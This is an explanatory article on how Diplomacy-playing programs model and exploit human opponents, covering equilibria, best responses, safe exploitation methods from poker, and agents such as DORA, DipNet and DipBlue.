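# Modelling human players to exploit them in Diplomacy

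## What is there to model and exploit in a game of Diplomacy?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and released it in 1959. The players command armies and fleets, but they spend much of the game talking. They form alliances, plan joint attacks and eventually turn on one another. Chance decides only which country each player gets, so the course of the game depends on the players' choices.

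A player or computer program that can predict the other six players therefore has a large advantage. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have written Diplomacy programs since the 1980s, but for a long time these programs used hand-written rules and played poorly against people. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, credit the breakthrough to a neural network that learned to imitate recorded human games.

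### The rules

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The board has 75 provinces on land and sea, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, which leaves twelve neutral. A player may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls, so capturing a centre usually adds a unit and losing one removes a unit. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

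A game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. Each turn opens with negotiation. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) allows 30 minutes for this at the start of the game and 15 minutes on each later turn. The seven players then secretly write one order for each of their units and reveal their orders simultaneously. Centres change hands only after the Fall turn, when each occupied centre goes to the player whose unit is there.

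There are four kinds of order:

- Hold: the unit stays where it is.
- Move: the unit goes to an adjacent province and attacks any unit already there.
- Support: the unit stays put and lends its strength to another unit's move or defence, in a province that it could have entered itself.
- Convoy: a fleet at sea carries an army from one coast to another.

All units have a strength of one, and a province holds only one unit. When equal forces meet, neither advances, so an army needs another unit's support to push out another army. Players start with three or four units and soon run short of support from their own, but a unit can also support another player's unit, even if that player never asked for help. An attack on the supporting unit usually cancels its support, unless the attack comes from the disputed province.

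Agreements in Diplomacy are not binding, so players may say anything during negotiation and then write whatever orders they like. Renegade Game Studios even uses a lie to illustrate a rule about blocked units. In the example, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia but orders it to hold, and two German units get stuck behind it.

Players call messages "press". In full-press Diplomacy they negotiate freely in private, and in no-press Diplomacy they cannot send messages. Kramár and colleagues point out that the games are otherwise identical, because a conversation affects the board only if it leads a player to write different orders.

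*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) explains that players in no-press games still communicate by using orders as signals. Supporting another player's unit proposes an alliance. An impossible order can also be a signal. If Russia supports a move from Paris to London, which are not adjacent, it may be suggesting that France attack England. Players can easily violate these conventions by accident. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which Diplodocus, a no-press agent built by Meta, moved into an Austrian home centre early on, which players of this variant would often see as an act of war.

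### One promise, kept and broken

Suppose it is a Fall turn. Turkey has an army in Bulgaria, which is a Turkish centre, and wants neighbouring Rumania, where a Russian fleet is sitting. Austria has an army in Serbia, next to both provinces, and a fleet in Greece. During negotiation Austria promises to support the Turkish attack. The situation comes from the sample game that Renegade Game Studios prints, in which Austria does give the support. Stripped of the other units nearby, it could go either way:

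| | Austria keeps its promise | Austria breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish army in Bulgaria | Moves to Rumania | Moves to Rumania |
| Austrian army in Serbia | Supports the Turkish move | Moves to Bulgaria |
| Austrian fleet in Greece | Holds | Supports the move to Bulgaria |
| Russian fleet in Rumania | Holds | Holds |
| Strength in Rumania | Turkey 2, Russia 1 | Turkey 1, Russia 1 |
| Strength in Bulgaria | No attack | Austria 2, Turkey 1 |
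| Change in centres | Turkey +1, Russia −1 | Austria +1, Turkey −1 |

If Austria keeps its word, two units push against one and the Russian fleet has to retreat. If Austria instead attacks Bulgaria, the Turkish army attacks alone, bounces off an equal force and is still in Bulgaria when the Austrians arrive with double its strength. A milder breach is for Austria to leave its army idle, in which case the Turkish attack fails and no centre changes hands.

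Until the orders were revealed, the Turkish player had the same board and the same promise to judge by in every version. The versions differed in the orders Austria was going to write, which is what a model of the other player has to estimate.

### Policies, models and best responses

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each position. If Austria keeps promises not to attack its ally seven times in ten and breaks them the other three, it is following a policy, even if the player doesn't think of it that way. Turkey cannot see this policy and can only estimate it. An estimate of another player's policy is called an *opponent model*.

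One way to get such an estimate is an *imitation model*, a network trained to predict the moves people made in recorded games. Training adjusts the network to assign as high a probability as possible to those moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this method behavioural cloning in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The resulting model describes what people tended to do in similar positions, so it may be quite wrong about a particular player.

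Human play has regularities that a network can learn. In the more than 150,000 games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Austria survived in only 9% of those that Turkey won, while England, which is far from Turkey, survived in 78%. They also found that the orders from the previous movement phase were enough to infer the powers' current relationships, so their network takes those orders as input along with the board.

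Imitation can also narrow the search for good moves. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has about 26¹⁰, or 140 trillion, possible combinations of orders, too many for any program to examine. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses an imitation model to pick the most likely actions for each player and searches only among those.

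Once Turkey has a model of Austria, it can look for a *best response*, the policy that scores highest against the other players' given policies. Suppose Turkey has a second army in Constantinople. It can use that army to support Bulgaria, so that Austria's two units meet two defenders and nothing changes, or it can attack Rumania. If *p* is the probability that Austria keeps its promise, the attack gains a centre with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected change is 2*p* − 1. Against an Austria that keeps its promise seven times in ten, the expected gain is 0.4 of a centre, so attacking is the best response. At *p* = 0.4, attacking would lose 0.2 of a centre on average, so Turkey should hold Bulgaria.

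An *equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If this turn were the whole game, and each side cared only about its own count of centres, Turkey would hold in every equilibrium. If Turkey attacks even occasionally, Austria does better by always betraying it, and if Austria always betrays it, Turkey does better by holding. Equilibrium play therefore earns Turkey nothing here. The 0.4 of a centre that Turkey can win from a mostly honest Austria comes from *exploitation*, which means earning more than equilibrium play would by using predictable features of how others play. Exploitation need not involve deceit, since Turkey does exactly what it told Austria it would do.

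The real game continues after this turn, and Austria may need Turkey's help two years after betraying it. This is one reason people keep promises even when they would gain more this turn by breaking them.

A policy's *exploitability* is how much an opponent who knows the policy can gain against it. For example, suppose an attacker can enter either of two centres and a defender can cover only one. A defender who covers each of them half the time loses a centre in 50% of cases, whatever the attacker does. A defender who covers the first centre 70% of the time loses a centre in 70% of cases, 20 percentage points more, to an attacker who has noticed the habit and always goes for the second. This is why players who move simultaneously usually have to vary their actions at random, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) observe in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*.

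With seven players the measurement takes more work. Gray and colleagues let one player at a time switch to a best response while the other six keep their policies, note how much that player's score rises, and average the rises over all seven. At an equilibrium the average is zero. (What equilibrium play guarantees to the person using it is a separate question, and with seven players the answer is less comforting than with two.)

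### Why 14.3% is the score to beat

About 60% of the human games in the collection of Paquette and colleagues ended in a draw, often because the other players joined forces to stop a leader. Counting wins would throw away most of what happened in those games. The official rules let all survivors share a draw equally, but most of the research uses the *sum-of-squares score*, which divides a player's squared count of supply centres by the sum of all players' squared counts:

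score of player *i* = *C*ᵢ² / (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²)

If a game ends in a draw with five survivors on 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the squares of their centre counts are 100, 64, 36, 25 and 25, which add up to 250. The leader scores 100/250, or 40%. The other survivors get 25.6%, 14.4%, 10% and 10%, and the two eliminated players get nothing. An equal split would have given each survivor 20%.

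Squaring makes the leader's next centre valuable. If the leader had taken one more centre from a player on five, it would have scored 121/262, or 46.2%, and the victim would have dropped from 10% to 6.1%. The other players would also have lost a little despite keeping all their centres, with the player on eight falling from 25.6% to 24.4%.

The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is one seventh, or 14.3%. In the *1v6 test*, one agent plays against six copies of another. If the lone agent were identical to the other six, it would average 14.3% over many games, so a higher average means it does better against them than another copy would. When Gray and colleagues improved an existing imitation model, the new version scored 20.2% against six copies of the old one. The old version scored 11.6% with the roles reversed.

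A 1v6 score depends heavily on the six opponents, and 30% against weak opponents may be a worse result than 18% against strong ones. The score also depends on the starting country. In the human records, Turkey won 7.2% of games outright and Italy won 3.6%. To account for this in their games against people, Gray and colleagues also reported a score that weighted the seven countries equally.

### Three things that "exploit" can mean

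In game theory, "exploit" has the narrow meaning given above. In discussions of Diplomacy agents, it also covers conduct that most people would judge quite differently, and the evidence is better for some kinds of exploitation than for others.

The simplest form of exploitation is profiting from predictable moves, as when an attacker notices that the defender favours one centre, or Turkey counts on Austria's usual honesty. It requires no conversation. The evidence for it is also the most direct, because researchers can fix the policies of six players, give the seventh a model of them and measure over many games whether it scores above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players. The main doubt is whether the result carries over to people, because six copies of one network are much easier to model than six strangers.

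Austria's seizure of Bulgaria differs because it exploits another player's trust. It works only because Turkey relied on a promise and sent its army the other way. Kramár and colleagues tested this with agents that could agree on formal contracts about the next turn's moves. Agents that broke contracts when it suited them won two to three times as often as agents that always honoured them, but this advantage shrank dramatically once the others began to punish the offenders. This experimental evidence is fairly strong, but it comes from programs exchanging contracts in a fixed format. People who have been lied to may hold a grudge for longer than these agents did, or forgive sooner.

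A player can also profit by changing what another player believes. Suppose Turkey plans to hold because it puts the chance of Austrian support at 0.4. A friendly message from Austria raises that estimate to 0.6, and Turkey's best response becomes attacking Rumania. Austria has then created the opening it needs instead of waiting for one. This kind of influence can be harmless, since Turkey gains Rumania if the message is sincere. *Manipulation* more narrowly means choosing a message or move for its effect on what another player believes or does, in a way that does not serve that player.

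Evidence for this kind of influence is the hardest to get, because it requires knowing what the recipient would have done without the message. It is especially hard to get with an agent such as Meta's Cicero, which negotiated with people in English. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from human games for eight tactics, including compliments, reassurance and talk about specific moves. Use of each tactic correlated with gaining more centres that year, with correlations from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for talk about moves. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains.

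Good talkers may win centres, but winning centres may also make a player more influential, because a player who is already doing well has more to offer and more people who want to hear from them. A correlation between talking well and winning centres also does not show whether a message changed somebody's mind or merely confirmed a plan both players already had.

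## Why is equilibrium play not enough against people?

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to earn at least a certain amount on average, called the *value* of the game, whatever the opponent does. If the game is balanced, this player will not lose on average to anyone. The guarantee rests on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

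At an equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by switching to another policy. In a game of this kind, one player's loss is the other's gain, so the switch cannot hurt the player either. The equilibria are also interchangeable, as Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) note in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. If two players follow different equilibria, their policies still form an equilibrium with the same value. A program can therefore compute its policy in advance without knowing who it will face. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, trace the superhuman poker programs of the past decade to this guarantee.

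The guarantee only sets a minimum, though. Against people with predictable habits, an equilibrium policy may earn much less than one that exploits those habits, and with seven players the guarantee no longer holds.

### The price of playing safe

In the earlier example, the attacker can strike either of two towns, A and B, and the defender can guard only one. The attacker scores 1 for striking an unguarded town and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, each side picks a town by tossing a coin, so the attacker averages 0.5 per round.

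Now suppose that people guard A 70% of the time. The coin-tossing attacker succeeds in 30% of its strikes on A and 70% of those on B, so it again averages 0.5. It would earn 0.5 against any other defender too, so it is safe, but it gains nothing from people's habit of guarding A. An attacker who always strikes B earns 0.7.

That attacker is easy to stop once somebody notices. A defender who guards B every time holds it to 0. If a share *e* of defenders notice and the rest keep their habit, always striking B earns

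0.7(1 − *e*)

If one defender in ten notices, the attacker still earns 0.63. Once the share of defenders who notice, *e*, exceeds 2/7 (about 29%), the attacker earns less than the 0.5 it would get by tossing a coin.

The attacker therefore has to estimate how people defend and how many of them will notice they are being exploited and adapt. Records of past games help much more with the first estimate than the second, because they mostly show how people defended when nobody was exploiting them. A defender could also guard A for a few rounds to mislead the attacker, then switch. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) treats deceptive opponents and inaccurate models as separate problems, and finds that most earlier methods handle only one of them well.

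### Exploiting one opponent at limited risk

Johanson and colleagues measured how badly a best response can fail in two-player Texas hold'em. They recorded seven poker programs, typically for 5 million hands each, and modelled each one from how often it folded, called or raised in each type of situation. They then computed a best response to each model in a simplified version of the game. The easiest program to exploit was A60. In the table below, winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

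| Policy | Against A60 | Average against the other seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium program | +93 | +51 |
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | +7 |

(The seven others include the near-equilibrium program, which scores zero against itself.)

The best response won 23 times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, but it lost to every other opponent. It lost 701 per hand to A80, a failed experiment that was itself highly exploitable, which is almost as much as it would have lost by folding every hand.

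Johanson and colleagues proposed a remedy called the *restricted Nash response*. Suppose a player has studied an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way, but has no idea how it will play the other 25%. The player can solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow a model of the old version with probability *p*, here 0.75, and can otherwise play any way it likes. At *p* = 0 the solution is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for any *p* above zero, no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model.

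In the two-town game, this method tosses a coin when *p* is below 5/7 and always strikes B when *p* is above it. This is the same break-even point as before, since the opponent is then free 2/7 of the time. In poker, which involves far more decisions, the change is gradual, so a player can give up a little profit for a large reduction in risk. For the table, the researchers chose *p* so that the worst possible loss was about 100 per hand. The resulting policy still won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, and roughly broke even against the others.

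*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets the stricter condition that the player must never put the value of the game at risk over repeated play. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) explains that the player tracks its profit from the opponent's mistakes and risks at most that amount.

This is safer but rules out a lot of exploitation. In the two-town game, the coin-tossing attacker earns exactly 0.5 against a defender who favours A, so it never builds up a surplus to risk. It would gain one only if the defender blundered, for example by leaving both towns unguarded. The attacker would then earn 1 instead of 0.5 and could strike B in the next round without tossing the coin, because even a failure would leave its average at 0.5. This attacker therefore can't exploit a lopsided habit, although a model of human play tends to pick up just such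 habits.

Li and Huang's more recent program applies even stricter checks. It counts how often an opponent takes each action and ignores any deviation from equilibrium until the statistics clearly confirm it. It then computes a restricted response, searches the whole game for the most damaging reply, and uses the response only if the possible loss is within a fixed budget. If the model is wrong, the program may miss profit, but it cannot lose more than the budget. In Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker, it earned 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for enough evidence to exploit fully, and it always stayed within budget. In a larger version of Leduc, it often ran out of hands before it could confirm any deviation.

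A Diplomacy player has even less data on each opponent, since it meets a given stranger for one game rather than for hundreds of hands. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls the success of opponent modelling to date "quite limited" even in the games this research usually studies.

### What changes with six opponents

The seven scores in Diplomacy always add up to 100%, so the game is still zero-sum, but any two players can gain together at a third's expense. The argument for the guarantee therefore no longer holds. If Turkey changes its policy and ends up no better off, Austria may still lose heavily, because Russia can gain what Austria loses. Two players who change their plans together may also both gain, since an equilibrium only rules out gains from deviating alone.

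Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy can earn arbitrarily little, as *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) points out. A cautious player could instead choose the policy with the best worst case. In Diplomacy the worst case is that all six opponents attack at once, and probably no policy survives that for long. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) notes that the game is designed so that no one can win without help. A player who prepares only for the worst case would never rely on an ally, and so would give up its main way of winning.

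Equilibria also stop being interchangeable. Ganzfried illustrates this kind of game with Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the swerver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses, and if both go straight, each loses 10. It is an equilibrium for one driver to swerve and the other to go straight, whichever driver swerves. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which the other swerves, they crash.

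In another equilibrium, both drivers swerve 90% of the time. A driver who follows it against someone who always goes straight loses 1.9 on average, whereas a driver who always swerves loses only 1. So an equilibrium player can do worse than a player who assumes the worst about the opponent.

Diplomacy players run into the same problem whenever they try to cooperate. Take Austria and Turkey again, each with an army next to the Russian fleet in Rumania, and suppose both want to drive it out. They succeed if one attacks and the other supports. If both attack, they fail because their attacks are equally strong, and if both order support, nobody attacks. Having Austria attack with Turkey's support is stable once both players expect it, and so is the reverse, but in no-press Diplomacy they cannot discuss which one to use.

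People solve such problems with conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues, in their paper on Diplodocus, call language the clearest example. A program that learned to communicate only by playing with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however much computing power it had. People may use only a small subset of the conventions that would work, so a program could find a workable convention that people don't use.

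The methods for safe exploitation depend on the same properties of two-player games. The proof for the restricted Nash response assumes that the unrestricted part of the opponent minimises the player's winnings by maximising its own. This does not hold when a third player can collect the difference. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method limits losses relative to the value of the game, but with seven players, different equilibria can give a player different scores, so there is no single value to protect. Li and Huang's check searches every possible line of play for the most damaging reply. In Diplomacy, it would have to search a game tree that Anthony and colleagues estimate has 10⁹⁰⁰ positions, and allow for six opponents acting together.

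Ganzfried extended the idea of safety to more players in his 2022 paper. In his *safe equilibrium*, each opponent tries to hurt the player with some chosen probability and otherwise pursues its own interests. He proved that such an equilibrium always exists, and that computing one is at least as hard as computing an ordinary equilibrium, a problem with no known fast general solution. In his definition, hostile opponents act separately, so it doesn't cover an alliance that plans a joint attack. A safe equilibrium gives the player a sensible response to particular beliefs about the others, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum score if those beliefs are wrong.

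Equilibrium methods can still work well without a guarantee. A program based on them beat human experts at six-player poker. Anthony and colleagues explain that poker players often fold early, leaving only two in the hand, and that the rules prohibit collusion. Diplomacy players, in contrast, have to form alliances.

### DORA learns without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues tested how far equilibrium play could get without any human data. Their agent DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration) started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It has two main parts: a value network, which estimates how well each player will do from a given position, and a proposal network, which suggests plausible sets of orders. On each turn of a training game, the program goes through four steps:

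1. The proposal network generates 250 sets of orders for each player, and the program keeps the 50 most likely.
2. An algorithm called regret matching looks for an equilibrium of this one turn among the candidates, using the value network to score the resulting positions. It simulates the turn 256 times. After each simulation, it works out how much better each player would have done with each alternative, and it then makes the orders with the most accumulated "regret" more likely.
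3. The program tries out variations on the best candidates by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. If a variation beats the current equilibrium, the program adds it to the candidates and recomputes the equilibrium.
4. The program usually plays orders drawn from the equilibrium, with some random exploration. It then trains the value network to predict the equilibrium's score and the proposal network to predict its orders.

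The variations matter because good orders can be extremely rare. In one game against a human, the agent played France and had an army in Tyrolia, next to several enemy centres. Austria had more than four million possible sets of orders, and only two of them would dislodge the army and cut off its retreat to the east. The proposal network generated neither, so the agent rated France's position as strong. Human players quickly spotted the danger. The final version of DORA learned to find these orders.

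Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA, which has no model of how people play, on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which uses the same map and target of 18 centres. They recruited five leading players of the variant from the website webDiplomacy, including the top-ranked one, and let them practise against the agent as much as they liked. DORA's average score over the 26 official games was 87%, or 78% after the researchers corrected for the luck in its own random choices. None of the five players had a winning record against it.

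DORA was still far from an exact equilibrium. When the researchers froze DORA and trained another agent only to beat it, that agent won 90.5% of the games. It still won 85.8% when DORA could also search for variations during play. The exploiting agent had a large advantage over the human players, because it could compute DORA's policy on every turn before choosing its own orders. Even so, the result shows that an agent can beat the best people without the protection that the minimax theorem guarantees.

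### Strong agents with incompatible conventions

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA on the full seven-player game and ran 1v6 tests in both directions. Its opponents included DipNet, the imitation model of Paquette and colleagues, and SearchBot, the agent of Gray and colleagues that searches for an equilibrium among likely human moves. Bakhtin and colleagues also built a human-initialised agent, which began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play. During self-play, it kept taking its candidate moves from the original imitation model.

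| First agent and second agent | First agent alone against six of the second | Second agent alone against six of the first |
|---|---|---|
| DORA and DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA and SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA and the human-initialised agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA and a second DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| Human-initialised agent and SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |

If two agents differed only in strength, the stronger one should score above the equal share of 14.3% when it plays alone against six copies of the weaker one, and the weaker one should score below that share when it is alone. DORA and DipNet fit this pattern, with DipNet the weaker of the two. But DORA and SearchBot each score below an equal share when alone against six copies of the other, and the lone SearchBot scores almost nothing.

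The match between two DORAs is the best evidence that DORA's poor results weren't due only to learning the full game badly. Weak learning may have contributed, because the researchers had saved computing time by giving it a smaller network than in the two-player variant and training it without the variations at first. But the two agents were trained the same way and differed only in the random seed, so there is little reason to expect a large difference in strength. Each still scored far less than an equal share when it played alone against six copies of the other. They had apparently settled on different ways of coordinating, and the lone agent didn't follow the convention the other six shared.

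Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplomacy probably has many equilibria and that each training run reaches a different one. The scores are consistent with this but don't prove it. Regret matching isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with seven players. A value network trained only on games between copies of the agent may also misestimate the value of positions that other players create, which would lower the lone agent's score even if no convention were involved. Either way, playing well with copies of itself is weak evidence of how an agent will play with anyone else.

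The human-initialised agent, which began self-play from human habits, scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4% after 300,000. When self-play could also change the candidate moves, the score was only 18.6% after the same amount of training. Self-play rewards whatever works against the agent's own copies, so the agent can drift away from human conventions when other conventions work just as well.

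## How do agents predict what human players will do?

Unlike DORA, some agents are meant to cooperate with people or exploit their habits, so they have to predict people's moves. Early programs kept a separate estimate of each opponent and updated it with hand-written rules. From 2019, researchers instead trained a single neural network on many thousands of recorded games and used it to predict every player's moves.

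### Hand-written estimates of each opponent

Diplomat, which Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann developed in the 1980s, was one of the first programs to negotiate with people in Diplomacy. It exchanged messages in a formal language, in which England could, for example, propose an agreement with France against Germany. It used each player's moves and messages to estimate their willingness to take chances, which helped it judge what they might do, and their loyalty, which helped it judge whether they would keep an agreement (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989, *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations*). It also assessed the other players' relations with one another to detect dangerous coalitions (Kraus and Lehmann, 1988, *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment*).

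Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann examined 63 agreements that Diplomat had signed. In 92% of them, it correctly predicted whether its ally intended to keep the agreement. The researchers don't report how often the allies intended to do so, which makes this figure hard to interpret. If the allies meant to keep 58 of the 63 agreements, a program that always predicted loyalty would also have scored 92%.

DipBlue, a later program, reduces its relationship with each opponent to one number, the trust ratio (Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, *DipBlue*, 2015). The ratio starts at 1 and rises when the opponent keeps an agreement, or is nearby but does not attack. It falls when the opponent attacks or betrays DipBlue. An attack by a trusted ally lowers the ratio more than the same attack by an enemy, so that the program reacts quickly when an alliance breaks down.

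The trust ratio affects DipBlue's choice of orders in two ways. When an ally asks for a particular order, DipBlue multiplies the value of that order by its trust in the ally, and accepts if the result beats the order it had planned. Trust also makes attacks on an opponent less attractive, while distrust makes them more attractive. To see how this works, suppose DipBlue plays Turkey and has an army whose best independent order is worth 12 points. Supporting Austria and attacking Austria are each worth 10 points before the adjustment for trust. With invented numbers for the size of each update, and attacks divided by trust, the values could change like this:

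| Austria's latest action | Trust ratio | Value of supporting Austria | Value of attacking Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Keeps an agreement | 1.25 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Attacks a Turkish centre | 0.75 | 7.5 | 13.3 |

At first, the army follows its independent order. Once Austria has kept an agreement, the best choice becomes supporting Austria, then attacking it after the betrayal.

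Ferreira and colleagues tested DipBlue against other programs, playing 70 games with each line-up. They measured its average finishing position, where 1 is best and seven equal players would each average 4. Against six copies of DumbBot, a simple program that doesn't negotiate, DipBlue averaged 4.63. A version without negotiation or trust did better, at 4.3. The researchers suggest that DipBlue became too aggressive towards neighbours that had attacked it.

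In these tests, none of which involved human players, DipBlue did best alongside a program that negotiated but couldn't detect broken agreements. Its advantage shrank when its partner was another DipBlue, which could detect them. The best result therefore shows that DipBlue gains from betraying a partner that can't detect it, but gives little evidence of whether the trust ratio predicts behaviour accurately.

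Other researchers also struggled to write programs that negotiate well. The 2018 Diplomacy challenge at the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition had no winner. Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita won the 2019 challenge.

A trust ratio also can't predict which of many possible sets of orders Austria will submit, even if it shows Turkey that Austria is unreliable. To predict the orders, an agent needs an estimate of Austria's whole policy.

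### How an imitation model turns a position into orders

DipNet, the imitation model of Paquette and colleagues, estimates such a policy from recorded games. To predict one power's orders, it goes through four steps:

1. It encodes the board. For each province, the input includes any unit there, the unit's owner and the owner of any supply centre.
2. It encodes the orders from the previous movement phase. If an army in Marseilles supported an army from Paris into Burgundy, the input records who owned each army and who held Burgundy.
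3. It combines information from neighbouring provinces. The network has 16 layers, and each layer mixes a province's data with that of the provinces next to it, so a threat several provinces away can affect the prediction. The calculation also depends on the season and the power whose orders the network is predicting.
4. It produces orders one unit at a time, moving roughly from the top left of the map to the bottom right. For each unit, it assigns a probability to every legal order, taking into account the orders it has already produced.

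The last step matters because a player's orders have to fit together. If *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on are the orders, the network calculates the probability of the whole set as

P(*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ) = P(*o*₁) × P(*o*₂ given *o*₁) × … × P(*o*ₙ given all earlier orders)

where every probability also depends on the position. Take Austria's betrayal in Bulgaria again. Suppose the army in Serbia attacks Bulgaria 30% of the time, and the fleet in Greece supports it in 80% of those cases but never otherwise. The probability of a supported attack is then 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%.

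A network that predicted each unit separately would also learn that the fleet gives this support 24% of the time. But it would put the chance of a supported attack at only 0.3 × 0.24, or 7.2%, so Turkey would badly underestimate the danger. The network would also assign a 16.8% chance to the fleet supporting an attack that the army doesn't make.

In about two thirds of the games that Paquette and colleagues collected, players could negotiate in private, but the dataset doesn't include their messages. The network was therefore trained on many moves that players had agreed on, without the conversations behind them. It may be unable to distinguish a support order that was promised from one that came as a surprise.

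Gray and colleagues trained an improved model, which they call the *blueprint*, on a smaller but better documented set of 46,148 games from webDiplomacy. The network's input included whether players could send messages in each game. The researchers used anonymous player IDs to rate the players and trained only on the moves of those with above-average ratings. The blueprint therefore estimates what a fairly good player would do and may be less accurate for a beginner.

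Diplomacy has more than 13,000 possible orders, and many of them rarely appear in the records. A network that treats each order as a separate item learns little about the rare ones. The blueprint also describes each order by its type and the provinces involved, so it can apply what it has learned from similar orders. This raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 62.0%, and further changes to the network brought it to 62.9%.

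### What an accuracy of 62% means

Accuracy is the share of orders for which the model's most likely prediction matches what the person did. The first column of the table below shows accuracy when the model predicts each order after receiving the person's actual orders for the earlier units. The second shows accuracy when the model relies on its own predictions for those units. The third shows how often it predicts all of a power's orders correctly. All the figures come from Paquette and colleagues.

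| Version of the model | One order, given the person's earlier orders | One order, given its own earlier predictions | Complete set of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 61.3% | 47.5% | 23.5% |
| DipNet without the previous phase's orders | 60.3% | 45.6% | 23.0% |
| Legal orders only, without the board | 47.8% | 26.5% | 14.7% |
| Untrained network choosing among legal orders | 6.6% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

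The figure of about 62% is therefore the most favourable one, because in a real game Turkey doesn't see half of Austria's orders before predicting the rest. When DipNet has to build on its own predictions, an early mistake can lead to others, and its accuracy drops to 47.5%. It still gets the complete set of orders right almost a quarter of the time, despite the huge number of possible combinations.

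An agent has six opponents, however. If the model has a 23.5% chance of predicting each one correctly, and the six predictions are independent, it will be right about all of them only once in about 6,000 turns. Agents that plan with these models therefore consider many possible combinations of moves, weighted by probability, instead of relying on the model's top prediction.

Some of the 38% of moves that a model with 62% accuracy gets wrong may also be impossible to predict, because players can choose at random. The defender described earlier guards town A 70% of the time and town B 30%, at random. Even a perfect model of this defender can do no better than predict A every time, which gives 70% accuracy. Accuracy doesn't measure how good a model's probabilities are, and for planning these matter as much as the most likely move. A worse model that puts the chance of A at 99% is also 70% accurate,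 but it makes a strike on B look 99% likely to succeed, when the true chance is 70%.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily play better. When Gray and colleagues switched to the webDiplomacy games, measured accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.3%, while the model's score against six copies of DipNet rose from 15.0% to 17.5%. The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because the data had changed, but the results show why researchers measure playing strength separately.

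### Why a copy of human play falls short

Imitation models can play worse than the people they copy for several reasons. First, training rewards them for reproducing mistakes. If people blunder in a certain position 10% of the time, a perfect imitation model gives the blunder a 10% probability and makes it that often when it plays.

Researchers can reduce this problem by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that makes likely orders more likely. At temperature *T*, the model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 98.8% and 1.2%. Lowering the temperature makes the model a steadier player, but a worse description of people who blunder 10% of the time. Gray and colleagues ran their comparisons at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.1.

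An imitation model also copies moves without the calculation behind them. A person may choose an unusual order after checking that it works against every likely reply, whereas the network has only learned which orders tend to appear in similar positions. Gray and colleagues greatly improved their blueprint by adding a one-turn lookahead search, even when the search considered only two options. So the blueprint often already rated a better move as likely, but did not identify it as better.

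Averaging over different types of player can also make an imitation model's predictions wrong for every type. Suppose half of all Austrian players are loyal and keep 95% of their promises, while the other half are opportunists who keep 45%. A model that can't tell them apart will predict that Austria keeps its promises 70% of the time, which is true of neither group. When such a model plays Austria itself, it may act like a loyal ally on one turn and an opportunist on the next, though no player in the records did this.

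Moves in rare positions are harder still to predict, because people's games tend to follow familiar lines, so the records contain many common openings but few strange late-game positions. An agent that plays unlike a person can also steer the game into positions that rarely appear in the records. The network still produces probabilities in these positions, but bases them on little evidence.

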